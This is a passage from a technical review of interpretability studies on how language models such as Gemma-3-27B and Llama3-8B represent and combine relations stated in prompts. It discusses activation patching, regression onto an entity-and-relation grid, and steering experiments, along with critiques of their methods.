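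Two further checks on Gemma-3-27B tested whether the place part only records token position. The first swapped the states of Alice and Beth, which gave each the positional signal of the other's slot. The second used extra spaces to record each name at the other's position. The answers barely changed in either case, so token position is an unlikely explanation.

The order in which the prompts introduce people might still explain the results. The prompts always introduce the three people in the order of the chain, so Beth is both the second person mentioned and the one in the middle. The added difference likewise moves Daisy from first-mentioned to last-mentioned. Order alone can't produce the answers, because the relation is *daughter* in some prompts and *mother* in others. But the model might label people as first, second and third, and attach the relations to those labels.

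### When the model combines two links

The prompt doesn't state that Alice is Carol's grandmother. The model could work this out as it reads *Carol*, or only when asked. Qin and colleagues combined "Alice has daughter Beth" from one prompt with states for "Beth has daughter Carol" from another prompt, in which Beth was Alice's mother. If the states at *Carol* already contained her relation to Alice, they would carry over the wrong relation from the second prompt. The answers mostly followed the links in the combined states, so the models seem to store the two links and combine them when asked.

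Some results with family trees were exceptions. When Qin and colleagues exchanged the two prompts, Gemma-3-27B's answers to some questions followed the relation that the transferred states would have implied in their original prompt, but its answers to another question about the same mosaic did not. Some states apparently contain the combined relation as well, and it is unclear why the model uses it for only some questions.

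The links can also work in only one direction. An attention head uses vectors called keys to find earlier tokens and copies information from vectors called values. Qin and colleagues found that the models could still answer when only the keys in earlier layers and the values in later layers contained information about names, but not when this arrangement was reversed. This fits a process that uses the name in the question to find a place, then uses another place to find the answer's name.

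In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough to support the model's answers. Replacing Alice's selected values with Daisy's made the model name Daisy as Beth's mother, but it still named Beth as Alice's daughter. A test with only one of these questions could therefore miss that the edit changed one answer and not the other. The selected keys and values were not always necessary, because at some stages of the selection the ones left out could also support the answers.

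### Cells for entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer prompts with several relations per entity. A typical story describes three products and says which country each was manufactured in, designed in, exported to and banned in. Each of the twelve countries gets two numbers, one for its product and one for its relation, based on the order in which the story introduces them. If the second product is a radio designed in Brazil, *Brazil* gets [2, 2]. The dataset has 1,000 stories in each of five domains, such as products, jobs and cities.

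They then used partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in the hidden states that best track a set of labels. Two to five directions from a middle layer fit the labels nearly perfectly in both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The answers form a rough grid when plotted along the top two directions, with a cell for each pair of numbers. Relabelling the steps as 1, 5, 30 and 100 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4 still gave a good fit, so the states seem to preserve the order of the steps but not exact numbers.

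The more informative result is how well directions fitted on one set of stories predict the numbers in another. Dai and colleagues measure this by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the numbers that the prediction explains:

- Between the original stories and versions that shuffle or omit some relations for the second and third entities, $R^2$ was around 0.8.
- Directions also transferred well between most of 13 patterns of which entities have which relations. Transfer was worse between the simplest patterns and complex ones.
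- Between domains, $R^2$ varied widely, so there is no single set of directions that works everywhere.

Dai and colleagues improved transfer between domains by adding a shift to the states, and concluded that the domains share a common structure. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, as the difference between the two domains' average states in that cell. Adding this shift moves each cell's average exactly onto the matching average in the other domain, and would do so even if the cells had been arranged at random. Choosing the shift also requires knowing the correct cell. Using one shift for all twelve cells would be a fairer test.

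The relation numbers also confound meaning with order, because each domain in the example stories introduces its relations in a fixed order. For products, the number 4 always means "banned in". Directions that tracked meaning would then fit as well as directions that tracked order. Shuffling the later mentions doesn't separate the two, because each relation keeps its number. Dai and colleagues found that answers to similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar positions in the grid. Starting half the stories with the ban would show how much order contributes. The entity numbers don't have this problem, since the products change from story to story.

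### Moving an answer to another cell

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions that never name the relation, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" If the story has Sean living in Perm, the model has to return the city where Jose lives. They then moved the state at that city across the grid. The city's score was highest when the state was in its own cell and fell as the state moved away.

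Pushing states along the fitted directions also reduced accuracy sharply, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect. This control is fairly weak, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space may have little to do with anything the model uses. One would therefore expect accuracy to fall more along the fitted directions if they carried any information the task needs.

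The steering experiment is better evidence. Dai and colleagues shifted the state at *Perm* in the question by one relation number, which should make it indicate the next relation in the story. The score of Jose's home city fell, and the score of the city that matched the new relation rose. General damage could explain the fall but not the consistent rise. These scores don't show how often the model's top answer changed. A natural counterpart is to shift the entity number, which should lead to the same relation for another person.

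The grid also helped when associations learned in pretraining favored the wrong answer. In one test, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female. The method had to identify whether *female* described the nurse or the CEO. It was right 94% of the time when the correct answer went against the stereotype and 95% when it matched, so learned associations between occupations and gender had little effect.

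### Relations the question does not need

A model may also represent relations that the current question doesn't require. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) studied this in three small models with prompts such as "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears". The relation is whether the two people wear the same colour, which the model doesn't need to know to answer. This relation compares two attributes, whereas the one in the Alice and Beth example links two individuals.

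The design varies Lina's colour, Niko's colour and the person in the question independently, which gives eight prompts. From the middle-layer states at the name in the question, Shu isolated the part that depends on whether the colours match. Call it $I$ and split it in two:

$$I_{\text{Lina}} = I_{\text{shared}} + I_{\text{query}} \qquad I_{\text{Niko}} = I_{\text{shared}} - I_{\text{query}}$$

If the model represented the match only for one of the questions, the two parts would be equally large. If it represented the match in the same way for both, $I_{\text{query}}$ would be zero. The table gives the shared part's percentage of the two squared lengths, followed by the percentage of the colours' total effect on the state that comes from whether they match:

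| | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both questions | 94% | 87% | 82% |
| Effect of a match, same word | 5.5% | 48.0% | 56.2% |
| Effect of a match, different words | 0.5% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

The match is therefore represented in mostly the same way whoever the question is about. When each person also had a shape, the signal for matching colours remained about as strong in questions about shapes. But the last two rows suggest that much of this signal is a response to a repeated word. Their prompts use words that stand for categories, and the effect nearly disappears when two people share a category but not a word.

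Shu then removed the shared part from the state, inserted a direction estimated from prompts with other names, and measured the right colour's lead over the wrong one. Two controls used vectors of the same length: a random vector, to test whether any vector of that size would have the same effect, and the estimated direction with its sign reversed, to test whether the sign matters. In all three models, the estimated direction brought the lead closer to its original value than either control did.

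The inserted direction increased the right colour's lead by at most 0.012, or about 1% in the odds. Fact order had an effect over a hundred times larger. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lead was 1.57 lower when the fact in question came second. Shu alternated the order, so it doesn't favour one answer overall, but an average across both orders would hide this difference.

The same direction can also have opposite effects in different prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a fixed vector slightly raised the lead in prompts with the answers *orange* and *purple*, but lowered it in prompts where words stood for categories and the answers were *red* and *blue*. Shu explains that a signal shared by both questions can help choose between Lina and Niko only if later layers respond to it differently for each question.

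### Where the three accounts conflict

Qin and colleagues reject the idea of a tag, but the cells that Dai and colleagues describe look like tags, since the state at *Brazil* records which product and relation it belongs to. Unlike the tag that Qin and colleagues reject, a cell contains no names. If Eve's states in the mosaic contained "daughter of the first person", the model would name Alice as her mother, which is what it did. The mosaic experiment therefore rules out a tag that names Daisy, but not one that refers to her by number.

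The accounts also disagree about whether a person is identified by their place in the family (Qin and colleagues) or by the order in which people are introduced (Dai and colleagues). A different donor prompt could distinguish the two: "Eve has daughter Fiona. Daisy has daughter Eve." Eve is still in the middle generation, but she is now the first person introduced. If the tester replaced the first *Beth* with the last *Eve*, a code for place in the family would again make her Alice's daughter, while a code for order would put her in Alice's place.

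Findings also differ on when models work out relations that nobody has asked for. Qin and colleagues find that models mostly combine two links only after the question appears, whereas Shu detects the match between colours in the model's state even when the question doesn't need it. Both results can be right, because Shu read the state at the name in the question, after the model had seen both facts, and detecting a repeated colour word may need much less computation than working out who someone's grandmother is.

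Dai and colleagues found consistent steering effects across five domains, but they used directions fitted to the tokens they were steering. Shu saw the effect reverse after carrying one vector from one kind of prompt to another. A direction that works in the stories might therefore fail, or have the opposite effect, in a differently worded task.

### Why this does not settle how models store facts

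A model retrieves a relation stated in its prompt differently from a fact it learned in pretraining. The information about Alice's daughter exists only in the states for the words in the prompt, and attention has to retrieve it from there. When someone asks for the capital of France, no earlier token contains *Paris*, so the model has to produce it from its weights. The failure of the tag hypothesis for Alice and Beth is therefore not evidence against the view that the state at *France* collects France's attributes.

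Finding a common structure in how a model encodes relations stated in the prompt doesn't show that facts learned in training share one. Some common structure is to be expected when a model reads a new pair of names, because it has had no chance to memorise the pair and has to encode the link with the same weights it uses for every other pair. Success with invented families shows that a model can apply a relation to new individuals, but it could do so even if it had memorised each country's capital separately.

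The two kinds of relation might still share the step that selects an answer. Agarwal's patches moved a request for a language from a question about one country to a question about another, and the model had learned both answers in pretraining. One could insert the state from "The official language of France is" into a question about an invented country whose capital and language appear only in the prompt. If the model then gave that country's language, the same request would work on both learned and newly stated facts, even if the model stores them differently.
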